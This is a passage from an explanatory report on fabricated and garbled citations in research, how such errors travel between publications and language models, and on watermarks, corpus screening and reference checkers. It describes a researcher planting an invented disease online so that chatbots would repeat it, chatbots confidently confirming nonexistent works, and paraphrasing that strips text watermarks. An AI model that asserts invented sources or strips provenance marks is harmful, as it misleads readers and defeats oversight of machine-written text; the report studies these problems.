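An audit that checks only titles, as Zhao's and *GhostCite* do, would count this reference as correct. İlter found similar hybrids. Nine of the 13 fabrications attached a real work's subject to invented authors, and software that compared author names flagged only two of those nine. By contrast, Ansari classified 66 of GPTZero's 100 references as wholly invented and 27 as mixing real and false details. But GPTZero looked for references it couldn't verify, so its sample may contain fewer convincing hybrids than the published papers do.

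*Testing Our Foundations* counted three fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of computing education's main conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. They came from a handful of papers, so the exact size of the increase means little, but an increase is consistent with the larger audits.

### Fabricated references that appear in more than one paper

A fabricated reference in one paper spreads when others cite it, and audits have found some signs that this is happening.

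Zhao and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the references they couldn't match to any real work. Some already had entries there as works that other papers cite, and the share that did has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. These entries are the stub records that Tay describes. Misprints can create similar records, but they would hardly explain such a sudden rise.

Models seldom invent the same reference twice, so a false title in several papers usually suggests copying, though not necessarily between unrelated authors. The preprint and published version of one article may count as two citing papers, and authors reuse their own reference lists. Topaz's team also found 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. The team associates this pattern with paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts.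 A single paper mill could repeat a false reference many times without deceiving any other author.

Cases that people have examined provide better evidence. Sakai and colleagues found that a non-existent paper on attacking chatbots, "Distraction-based attack prompts", had a Google Scholar entry and was cited by more than one article. The University of Eastern Finland, one of the institutions behind the *Lancet* audit, said in an announcement that some fabricated citations had already been cited in other articles and had reached systematic reviews, but it gave no number.

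The most repeated error that *GhostCite* found was in citations of a real paper. Sixteen conference papers cited "AugMix", a 2020 paper on image recognition, with the wrong subtitle, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations to that version. The error probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, the website that hosted the paper. The button gave the wrong title to everyone who used it, so authors could repeat the error without copying from one another or using a chatbot.

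Databases may spread false references faster than reference lists do, at least in computer science. In *GhostCite*'s survey of 94 researchers, most said they prepared references with Google Scholar's cite button, while only about 5% copied them from other papers. In the same survey, 41.5% admitted to pasting in entries without checking them, and 23 of the 30 who had worked as reviewers did not thoroughly check references. If a fabricated work gets a record in Google Scholar, anyone who finds it there can export a neatly formatted reference to it.

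In the last step of Zhao's audit, a title with no matching document still counts as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it. The rule makes sense for old books and other works that exist only in print, which would otherwise look fabricated. But it would also count a fabricated title as real once several papers had cited it.

Suppose three papers cite the invented "Circadian Debt in Surgical Teams". It could pass as a real but obscure work, whereas a single citation would probably have left it unmatched in the search and added it to the excess. The estimate of 146,932 may therefore leave out the fabrications that have spread the most, and other checkers who accept a citation record as proof that a work exists will make the same mistake.

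Checking the supposed source by hand can sometimes settle whether a reference is real. The *GhostCite* team checked a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips, which a consistent group of researchers had cited but which appeared only in Google Scholar's citation records. The volume and page numbers didn't match the journal's issues for that year, and the journal's archive contained no such article. Even so, the article may not have been invented, because the team suspects that the citations refer to an internal or restricted document. An audit of millions of references can't check each one this closely.

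### AI assistants that name their sources

Answers from AI assistants reach readers without an editor, so errors should be more common there than in print, and in medicine they clearly are. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 28.3% of 300 references from three models were fabricated, and in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (2026), every chat tool but one returned some fabricated references. Both rates are far higher than any that auditors have found in journals. This may be because authors and editors remove most of the false references that models offer, or because most authors don't take references from chatbots, but the audits can't distinguish between these explanations.

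News is a useful test of AI assistants with search tools, because the original article is usually online. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, at Columbia University, published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

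The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 questions. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers. These rates don't apply to everyday questions about the news, because few people ask an assistant to identify an excerpt.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested more ordinary questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a serious problem with sources in 31%. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

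The 31% combines false attributions with answers that gave no source or gave sources that were misleading in some other way, so it is not a rate of false attribution alone. But the graders did judge whether a source supported the statement next to it, which the audits of scholarly references did not attempt. Both news studies used assistants from the first half of 2025, and later models may do better or worse.

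### What the audits leave out

None of the large reference audits checked whether the cited papers support the claims made about them. Before chatbots could have had much effect, Baethge and Jergas found major errors in 8.0% of the quotations they studied in medicine, about 30 times Zhao's estimate of the share of references in PMC that are fabricated. Most false attributions in medical papers would therefore probably remain even if every fabricated reference were removed.

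AI search tools may also be adding to these errors. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that fabricated references are "low-hanging fruit". He considers inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations a bigger problem, which researchers are "far from being able to even detect". To measure any increase, auditors would have to check a sample of new papers against their sources, as the older quotation studies did, and compare the error rate with the rate from before 2023.

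The audits also can't show that a model wrote any particular false reference. The evidence that AI is the main cause of the rise is strong but indirect. It consists of the rise's timing, its link with signs of AI writing, and the resemblance between the published fabrications and those that models produce in tests. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) suspect that people rarely invent references themselves, and know of no reported cases. Topaz's team was more cautious and also listed paper mills and deliberate misconduct as possible causes.

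The best evidence of how a single false reference arose is usually the author's account. Naddaf and Quill describe a dental paper that cited a garbled version of a preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, and one of its authors told them that the error had started with a chatbot's suggestion. Few authors volunteer such an account, and few have had to give one. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz's team completed their audit. Some of those papers' authors may not have used a chatbot, because fabricated references can also be exported from Google Scholar, and these look the same in print as ones pasted from ChatGPT.

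## Traced cases of errors passing between publications and models

Audits can count false references, but finding where a particular error came from requires tracing it back from text to text. Oddly worded errors, like misprints, are the easiest to trace because two people are unlikely to make the same one independently.

### A nonsense phrase in the training text

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a nonsense version of "scanning electron microscopy", a common way to image very small structures. In November 2022 a Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym noticed the phrase in a paper on wastewater and reported it on PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published work. According to Retraction Watch, Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then found several more papers containing it. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) report in *A weird phrase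 is plaguing scientific papers* that the phrase had appeared in 22 papers by April 2025.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has two likely explanations, and both may be right. Magazinov pointed to a two-column article from 1959 in which "vegetative" appears in the left column, directly across from "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read straight across the columns would have joined the two. Snoswell and colleagues trace the phrase to scans of two such papers from the 1950s, both in *Bacteriological Reviews*.

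The other likely origin is a translation error. In Farsi, the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019. A later correction fits this explanation, since the publisher MDPI changed "vegetative" to "scanning" in one of the affected papers.

To test whether language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell's team gave them passages from the original papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative.

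This is the clearest evidence that a published error has reached a model through training. GPT-3 had no search tool, so it could not have looked the phrase up, and older models given the same passages did not produce it. Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, but this is less certain because OpenAI has not published the training text. GPT-3 was also more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Larger models learn more from each exposure to a fact, so GPT-2 might have failed to learn the phrase even from the same pages.

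The evidence that models then put the phrase into new papers is much weaker. It became more common in the 2020s, as AI writing tools spread, but Retraction Watch found that most of the papers had authors from Iran. A Farsi translation error would explain that pattern better than chatbots, which people use all over the world. Some authors may also have copied one another. The wastewater paper, which Springer Nature retracted in 2024, matched a Farsi advertisement selling authorship, and Magazinov suspects that a network of fraudsters reused machine-written text. Neither investigation quotes an author who admits to getting the phrase from a model.

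Editors sometimes kept the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" after somebody pointed it out. Elsevier told Retraction Watch that it was shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

The case is also only indirect evidence about misattributions, because the phrase doesn't credit anything to anyone, though a model could presumably learn a fabricated title in the same way. The prompts came from the papers where the phrase began, so GPT-3 might seldom have written it in answer to an ordinary question about microscopes.

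The newest models in the test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, still produced the phrase. Both are now out of date, so the result doesn't show how the models of late 2026 respond. Newer models have probably trained on some of the many articles that explain the error. Snoswell and colleagues point out that filtering out every page containing the phrase would remove those articles too.

### An invented disease

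In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would treat it as real. They published blog posts about it and placed two papers on a preprint server. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), has invented authors and describes a trial of blue light on "fifty made-up individuals". It lists its funder as the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery".

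The preprint also lists fabricated references. Two have "Bixonimania" in their titles and are dated 2023, the year before the team first published the word.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The team publishes blog posts about bixonimania |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot calls it a rare disease |
| Late April 2024 | The first preprint appears |
| 27 April 2024 | The search tool Perplexity says that one person in 90,000 has it |
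| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears |
| 27 November 2024 | A paper in the medical journal *Cureus* cites the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the paper |
| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second preprint |

The dates of the chatbots' answers come from The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026), a newspaper column that draws on an investigation in *Nature*. These dates help to show how the disease reached the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how training works. She explains to Rachel Feltman in the interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she planted the disease where Common Crawl would collect it.

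The first answers came too soon for training to be a likely explanation. Copilot described the disease no more than about six weeks after the first blog post, and before either preprint was online. In that time, a crawler would have had to collect the post, and Microsoft or its supplier would have had to filter the text, train a model on it and release the model, whereas a search takes seconds. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and Columbia Journalism Review quotes Perplexity's promise that its content is "sourced from the Web in real time". Both tools probably retrieved the planted pages.

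The route is less clear for Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which also described the disease that April. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several of the answers that *Nature* collected, and some of them may not have come from the planted pages. Copilot's answer called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", which a model could write about any unfamiliar medical word. Gemini's answer gave "excessive exposure to blue light" as the cause. The name doesn't suggest that detail, but it could have come from the question, since some of the team's questions mentioned blue light.

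Training may have played a part later, since the preprints stayed online for almost two years. To distinguish the effect of training from that of search, someone would have had to ask the same models with search switched off. Neither *Smithsonian*'s account nor the interview describes such a test, though Osmanovic Thunström mentions that chatbots now take information from the internet in real time.

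At first, when Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbots began with conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the usual causes and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) then described the disease in a real medical study, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*. They examined 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes, a condition doctors call periorbital melanosis (POM). They wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second preprint.

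Most checks for false references would not have flagged this citation. The preprint was online, the link led to it, and it contained the claim that Banchhor and colleagues credited to it, so by the usual definition this isn't a misattribution. However, the study behind the claim never took place. A reader could discover this from the preprint's methods section but not from its title.

Nobody has shown that a chatbot led the three doctors to the preprint. They could have found it with an ordinary search for dark circles and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström believes that their paper made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but she doesn't compare chatbot answers from before and after the paper came out.

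*Cureus* took 16 months to retract the paper. According to the journal's *Retraction* notice (2026), the reason was three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and Banchhor and colleagues disagree with the decision. The preprint server posted its notice, *Withdrawn*, 11 days later, describing the content as fabricated.

### One record, 43 citations and at least 30 references

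Someone on Bluesky pointed out that Google Scholar listed a nonexistent paper with 43 citations. Tay investigated the reference, which at first looks like a fabrication that dozens of authors had copied. The paper's supposed authors, Williamson and Piattoeva, are real researchers who had published on related topics in 2019 and 2020.

Google Scholar dated two of the citing papers to 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay therefore suggested that people had created the reference by ordinary means, such as misremembering a title or merging two papers into one. Tay warned, however, that the citing papers came from poor sources and that their dates might be wrong.

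Google Scholar's dates seem to have been wrong, so the reference probably doesn't predate chatbots. A reader of Tay's article looked up the 44 citing works that Google Scholar listed by then and reported the results in a comment. Of the 41 that the reader could follow up, the oldest was dated 31 December 2023 and nearly all were from 2025. The 2019 paper cited a different work by one of the two researchers, and the journal's records indicated that the "2021" article arrived in 2025. The comment is better evidence than Google Scholar's dates because the reader checked the works themselves.

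The reader also found that the 41 works contained at least 30 different references rather than one, including nine to nonexistent books from the publisher Routledge, with various subtitles and years, and four to nonexistent encyclopedia entries with invented identifiers. Only three references were identical. Google Scholar's matching software had apparently merged the rest into one record.

Most of the 43 citations are therefore poor evidence of copying. Dozens of authors could each have asked a chatbot for a source on a similar subject and received the same two likely names with a different title, as happens when models are tested. Citation counts look the same whether models repeatedly invent a work or papers copy one error from each other, so a rising count for a nonexistent work doesn't by itself show copying.

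The merged record can still start the kind of copying it seems to show. Han, Manoharan and colleagues point out in *When Citations Lead Nowhere* (2026) that researchers may take its citations as confirmation that the work exists. Such a record is also hard to correct. The reader noted that one author had removed the false reference when revising a preprint, but that Google Scholar kept counting it.

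Tay showed that the same confusion can affect a model with a search tool. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the paper. ChatGPT answered confidently that the paper existed, and as evidence gave a page from another journal that only cited it. The paid version, which reasons for longer before answering, sometimes identified the paper as fake because it found the post on Bluesky, but its conclusion changed with the wording of the question.

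This case clearly shows that a published false reference led a model, through retrieval, to wrongly confirm that a paper exists. A few questions from one librarian can't show how often that happens, and OpenAI has since replaced those models. The earlier link, from a chatbot to the 41 works, is only inferred from their dates and the variety of the references.

### Nonexistent cases in a court order

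False references can gain more authority in court than in a journal, because a judge's order binds the people it concerns. A trial court in the US state of Georgia relied on two nonexistent cases when it refused to reopen a divorce. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the appeal judge Watkins (2025) explains how this happened.

The wife had moved to Texas, and the husband had given notice of the divorce by publication instead of having the papers delivered to her. She asked the court to set the divorce aside, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The husband's lawyer filed a response that cited the two nonexistent cases, and the trial court's order denying her request cited them again. The lawyer appears to have drafted that order too. If so, the lawyer carried the error from the response into the order, where it gained the court's authority.

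The order was harder to challenge because an appeal court normally presumes that a trial court followed the law. The husband argued that the order's factual findings were beyond review because the wife had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Watkins and two other judges held that the two nonexistent cases were enough to overcome the presumption.

In her appeal, the wife had pointed out the false cases. The husband's lawyer filed a brief that didn't address this, and 11 of its 15 case citations either didn't exist or had nothing to do with the argument. The brief cited one of them, "Johnson v. Johnson", to support a request for legal fees that Georgia law doesn't allow. On 30 June 2025 the appeal court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and gave the lawyer the maximum penalty of $2,500.

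The court records show how the bogus cases passed from the lawyer's filing to the order, and how the order was corrected, but not where the cases came from. The appeal court made no finding about who or what had put them in the order, and wrote that it could "only speculate" that AI had prepared the brief. In a footnote, it added that the share of bogus citations, 73%, was consistent with a study in which language models gave false answers to at least 75% of questions about a court's main ruling. This similarity is weak evidence that AI wrote the brief, because the number of false citations in a brief depends partly on how many the lawyer checks, and the study tested how models answer questions, not how they write briefs.

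The correction worked because an opponent had reason to look up each case and a higher court had the power to cancel the order. A false reference in a journal article rarely faces either check. The ruling also left a public warning that search tools can find. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, published the ruling's main passages three days later. But a warning doesn't always stop a search tool from repeating the error. Another reader of Tay's article reported that Perplexity and Google's AI Overview had seemed to confirm court cases already known to be fake.

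### Circular sourcing on Wikipedia

Circular sourcing created this kind of loop long before chatbots. A journalist or author repeats an unsupported statement from Wikipedia, and a Wikipedia editor then cites the new publication to support it. Tay calls this "citogenesis", a nickname from the webcomic *xkcd*.

In 2008, a student jokingly added to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". British newspapers and a university press book later used the name, and the Wikipedia article eventually cited a newspaper as evidence for it. Eric Randall described the case in *The New Yorker* in 2014.

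This case is easier to trace than any of those involving models. Wikipedia keeps a dated copy of every version of an article, so anyone can see that the joke came before the newspaper reports, and the student admitted making it up. The only step that has to be inferred is that the newspapers took the name from Wikipedia, directly or through each other, and they had no other obvious source. A model's parameters have no such history, so when GPT-3 completed the phrase about microscopes, researchers had to compare models to guess where it had learned it.

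### Whether any case shows the whole chain

In the complete chain, a model invents an attribution, someone publishes it, a later model learns it in training, and that model repeats it without searching. None of these cases shows all four steps. GPT-3 learned an error from its training text, but a scanner or a translator had made it. The papers GPT-3 learned from can't have contained chatbot mistakes, because it came out more than two years before ChatGPT. The nonexistent paper attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva comes closer, because models probably invented it, but it got back to models through a search tool rather than training.

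That case also shows why a complete chain would be hard to recognise. If a new model credited another nonexistent book to the same two researchers, it might have learned the reference from published papers or combined the same likely names again. Stronger evidence would be a model without a search tool exactly reproducing an arbitrary detail, such as an invented identifier, when models trained before the detail was published did not. Like a misprint repeated from one citation to another, this would suggest copying. With an open model such as Olmo 3, researchers could also check whether the reference was in the training text.

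Topaz's group has come closest to such a test so far, finding that models almost never reproduced the identifiers of published fabrications. The result provides no evidence that errors pass from publications to models through training, but it is too weak to rule that out.

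## Whether tracking where text came from can stop the spread

Investigators could only infer where GPT-3 had learned "vegetative electron microscopy", because OpenAI has not published the training text. Dozens of papers credit Williamson and Piattoeva with works they never wrote, and nothing in those papers shows whether a chatbot supplied the references. Better records of where the text came from might have answered both questions.

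Provenance records can show who or what wrote a text, where a claim came from, or which training documents shaped a model's answer. Knowing one may reveal nothing about the others. A student can write every word of a paragraph about tired surgeons and still cite an invented paper, "Circadian Debt in Surgical Teams". A record of authorship would correctly show that a human wrote the paragraph, but not that the cited paper doesn't exist.

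### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. If watermarks let developers recognise model-written pages, developers could leave those pages out of a training corpus, and search tools could rank them lower. Fewer published errors would then return to models through training and search.

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. A chatbot normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities that the model gives. SynthID-Text replaces that pick with a small tournament:

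1. The program combines the last four tokens with a secret key to compute a number called a seed.
2. For each round of the tournament, the seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1.
3. The program draws candidates according to the model's probabilities (eight of them for a three-round tournament) and pairs them off.
4. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round goes through, with ties broken at random. The final winner becomes the next token.

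Anyone with the key can recompute the scores for a finished text without running the model. For a text of T tokens and a tournament of m rounds, the detector takes the average:

Score = (1 / mT) · Σ_t Σ_ℓ g_ℓ(x_t, r_t)

Here g_ℓ(x_t, r_t) is the score of token x_t in round ℓ, given the seed r_t. Unmarked text scores about 0.5 on average, and marked text scores higher.

The mark is weak wherever the model has little choice. Take a tournament of one round, and let C be the probability that both candidates are the same token. If they are the same, the winner scores 1 half the time. If they differ, at least one of them scores 1 three times out of four. The winner's average score is therefore

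0.5 + (1 − C) / 4

When two words are equally likely, C is 0.5 and the average is 0.625. When the model is 99% sure of one word, C is about 0.98 and the average is only 0.505. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts would need about 87 tokens of the first kind to have an even chance of catching marked text, but about 55,000 of the second. SynthID-Text normally uses 30 rounds, which collect more evidence from each token, but extra rounds don't help when only one word is possible.

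A reference that a model knows well leaves little room for a watermark, because the model has few plausible words to choose from. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's "Principia", where the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark has no choice to influence. A fabricated reference could carry a stronger mark, since the model is choosing among many plausible names and titles, but these studies tested whole passages rather than references.

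But a reference is only about 50 tokens long. If the author wrote the rest of the paper without AI help, a scan of the whole paper would miss the marked reference among thousands of unmarked words. A journal could scan each reference separately, but with a 1% false-alarm rate it would wrongly flag at least one reference in a third of papers with 40 references.

### What rewriting does to the mark

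Because each token's seed depends on the four tokens before it, replacing one token can spoil the evidence at five positions. If an editor replaces 10% of the tokens at random, about 59% of positions keep their evidence, and if the editor replaces 20%, about 33% do.

Rewriting by another model damages a watermark more. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) reports that SynthID-Text detected 99.9% of unedited watermarked texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 35.1% after paraphrasing and under 2% after translation into German or French. Watermarks survive paraphrasing better in longer passages. In *BiMark* (2025), light paraphrasing cut the detection score from 97 to 50 out of 100 for passages of 50 tokens, but only from 100 to 97 for passages of 300.

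Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, got much worse results from an open-source version of SynthID-Text. It missed 24 of 30 unaltered marked texts, and 58 of 59 paraphrases of the texts it did detect lost the mark. It also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts. The cutoff probably caused many of the misses before paraphrasing. Tamim and Khan treated scores within 0.03 of 0.5 as uncertain, and 80% of the marked texts fell in that band. Other researchers usually set the cutoff to give a chosen rate of false alarms. The test was also small and did not use Google's own detector. The loss after paraphrasing is easier to believe, because Tamim and Khan cite a larger benchmark in which a single rewrite by ChatGPT pushed detection below 30% for all ten watermarks tested.

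People may paraphrase model text for innocent reasons, such as running a draft through a second chatbot to improve the English. The rewrite will usually leave names and titles unchanged, so it can remove the watermark but keep a false reference.

A watermark also identifies only the models that use it. Each company has its own key, and people who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. Detecting a mark doesn't show how much of the work the model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If a researcher writes a careful paper in Korean and has Claude translate it, every sentence of the translation carries the mark, even if the references are sound.

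### Screening a training corpus

Without a watermark, developers have to look for other statistical signs of model-written text. *SynthSentry* does this for whole batches of documents rather than single pages. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare word sequences thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. It then compares these three measurements, f, with their averages in text that predates chatbots, μ:

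s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Σ describes how much the measurements normally vary, individually and together, so a large s means the batch differs from older text more than usual.

In small tests, the score correctly ranked batches by how much synthetic text they contained, even when that text came from a model family the developers had held out. But a simple cutoff produced four times as many false alarms as intended, and the developers had to correct it. False alarms are a particular worry for legal, clinical and programming texts because people write them repetitively. The tests couldn't show whether removing the flagged text helps, because training on contaminated text hadn't made the models less accurate.

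A tool that detects model-written text can't pick out one false reference in a paper. If a person writes a paper and pastes in one invented title, the paper will look human-written because nearly all of it is. The audits suggest that most affected papers have only one or two fabricated references, so screening out model-written text would probably let most of those papers through.

Identifying a text's source also doesn't show whether the text is fit for training, as *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, October 2026) argues. Armstrong trained classifiers to tell which of seven models had written a passage about financial risk. One classifier was right 98.7% of the time on the original passages, 53.1% after paraphrasing, and 29.0% after a model had rewritten them in the style of company filings. Even when allowed to abstain, a classifier named a single wrong model for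 41% of the restyled passages, so tools for identifying sources can themselves produce misattributions.

Distinguishing model text from human text remained almost perfectly accurate after every kind of rewriting, but the comparison was easy because the model texts were summaries and the human texts were extracts from company reports.

Armstrong then had a small Qwen model write 160 texts, trained it on 80 of them, and repeated this for three rounds. One rule for choosing the 80 kept the texts whose source the classifier identified with the least confidence, and another kept those most predictable to a fixed reference model. The two rules chose quite different texts, but the models got worse at predicting human text at nearly the same rate. Perplexity rose by 7.4 points per round under the first rule, 7.5 under the second, and 7.4 when the texts were chosen at random.

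This is weak evidence that provenance doesn't help. The experiment had only five runs per rule and could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points per round or more. Every candidate text was model-written, so Armstrong did not test the most obvious use of provenance, separating human text from model text. But the argument doesn't depend on the experiment, because a model-written page with correct references is better training text than a human-written page that repeats a false one.

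### Marking duties in the European Union

Watermarks have spread partly because of Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has required companies that provide text, image, audio or video generators in the EU to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. Jarovsky (2026) reported the end of that grace period in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Large companies that don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

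The duty has exceptions that matter for references. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, it does not cover source code, short sequences of characters, or tools that only do standard editing. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of a code of practice on marking, said that watermarks harm quality only in very short texts, and that after discussions with major providers the threshold was 200 tokens (reported in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). A chatbot's answer to a request for one reference would often be shorter than that.

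The code is voluntary, as the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains, but companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the law. Anthropic says the code has around 190 signatories, and announced in August that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text worldwide.

Organisations and professionals who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have a separate duty to label it visibly. They are exempt if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance or an editor has taken responsibility for it. The European Commission gives academic peer review as an example, so a peer-reviewed article needs no label even if it contains a fabricated reference. The exemption makes sense if reviewers check sources, but Zhao and colleagues found that most fabricated references in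 bioRxiv preprints remained in the versions that journals published.

### Looking up references automatically

Reference checkers test whether the works cited in a text exist, regardless of who wrote the text. The software splits each reference into title, authors, year and identifier, searches one or more catalogues, and flags whatever it can't match. Topaz's team, for example, searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. A journal that runs such a check before publication can stop a fabricated reference before anyone copies it or any model trains on it.

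The precision of a checker is the share of its flags that turn out to be right. The audits of published papers and model output make it possible to compare several:

| Checker | What it flagged | Share confirmed on closer inspection |
|---|---|---|
| First version of İlter's audit | 939 references | 0% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 2,950 papers | 10% |
| *GhostCite* | 2,530 references | 29% |
| Naser | 75 references | 89% |
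| Topaz and colleagues | References in a test on 500 records | 91% |

Better software explains some of this range, but precision also depends on how common fabrications are in the material. If a share p of the references are fabricated, and the checker flags a share s of those and a share f of the real ones, then

precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

If a checker caught 95% of fabrications and wrongly flagged 1% of real references, only 20% of its flags would be right at the 0.27% fabrication rate that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central. That share would rise to 68% at the 2.2% rate in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, and to 99% if half the references were fabricated, as in the output of some chatbots. Naser's checker had the advantage of a higher fabrication rate because it worked on model output.

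The best time to run a checker is therefore right after a chatbot supplies a reference. False alarms are then few compared with real fabrications, and the author can still look for another source. Once the paper is published, someone has to sort through several false alarms for every fabrication.

Missed errors are harder to count, because nobody knows how many fabrications a checker has passed. İlter's first version missed every fabrication that closer inspection later found. Checkers that compare only titles or trust bare catalogue records miss the same kinds of errors as the audits that used those methods. The Decoder notes that *CiteAudit*, which tested automated checking, found commercial language models poor at catching reference problems.

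### Checking whether a source supports a claim

A reference can pass every catalogue check and still not support the sentence it follows. To find out whether it does, a checker has to isolate the claim, obtain the source, find the relevant passage and decide whether that passage supports the claim.

Language models can now do much of this checking. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, a checker for medical answers that cite web pages, and its verdicts matched the consensus of a group of doctors 88% of the time. They found that about 30% of individual statements made by GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited.

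A journal using a checker with 88% accuracy could get more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose the checker is right 88% of the time about both good and bad citations, and a paper has 50 citations, of which four (8%) seriously misrepresent their source, the rate that Baethge and Jergas found in medicine. The checker would flag about nine of the 50. Three or four of those flags would be correct, and the rest would be false alarms. An editor would save time by reading nine sources instead of 50, but couldn't reject a paper based on the flags alone.

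Some errors are also harder to detect than the average suggests. If a source says that nurses "may" respond more slowly and the citing paper drops the "may", the two sentences are almost identical. A checker also can't read a source it can't obtain, such as some of the documents behind the irrigation figures.

### Citations that record their purpose and evidence

Authors could make such checks easier by recording why they cite each work. Shotton (2010), in *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology*, offers 23 machine-readable labels for these reasons. An author can show that a citation uses data from the cited work, draws background from it, treats it as an authority, or refutes it. One citation can have several labels.

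Shotton cites Greenberg's study of muscle disease as a reason to label citations. If authors had done so, software could have drawn most of Greenberg's map, and a reader could have quickly seen that the most influential review relied entirely on other sources for its support.

Labels depend on the citing author having understood the paper. An author who misreads it will probably still choose "obtains support from" in good faith. The citation also still points to a whole paper, so the reader has to find the supporting passage.

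*Micropublications* (Clark, Ciccarese and Goble, 2014) goes further and attaches the evidence to the claim. The smallest micropublication is a statement with its attribution. A full one adds the data and methods behind the statement, the earlier statements it relies on, and any challenges to it. Because each statement links to the ones that support it, a reader or a program can follow the links back through any number of papers until they reach data or end.

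In the invented example, Okafor-Lund's statement that nurses "may" respond more slowly would link to reaction times from one ward. A later author who wanted to cite the paper for doubled prescribing errors would have to link to a statement about prescribing, which the paper doesn't contain. This requirement would prevent many quotation errors. It would also expose amplification, because a statement repeated in twenty papers would still lead back to a single set of measurements.

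Neither system has become a normal part of writing a paper. According to Clark and colleagues, earlier attempts at machine-readable summaries faltered because authors "have little incentive to formalize their claims, only to publish them", and the few who want to do it have poor tools. Authors also have to do the work, while later readers get most of the benefit. Clark and colleagues tried to reduce that work by letting authors keep their claims in ordinary language, with the hedges intact, and leaving any translation into formal code to someone else.

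Language models could presumably write the links for authors, which would remove much of the work. But models can make false links just as they can make false references, so someone would still have to check them.

### Teaching a model where it read something

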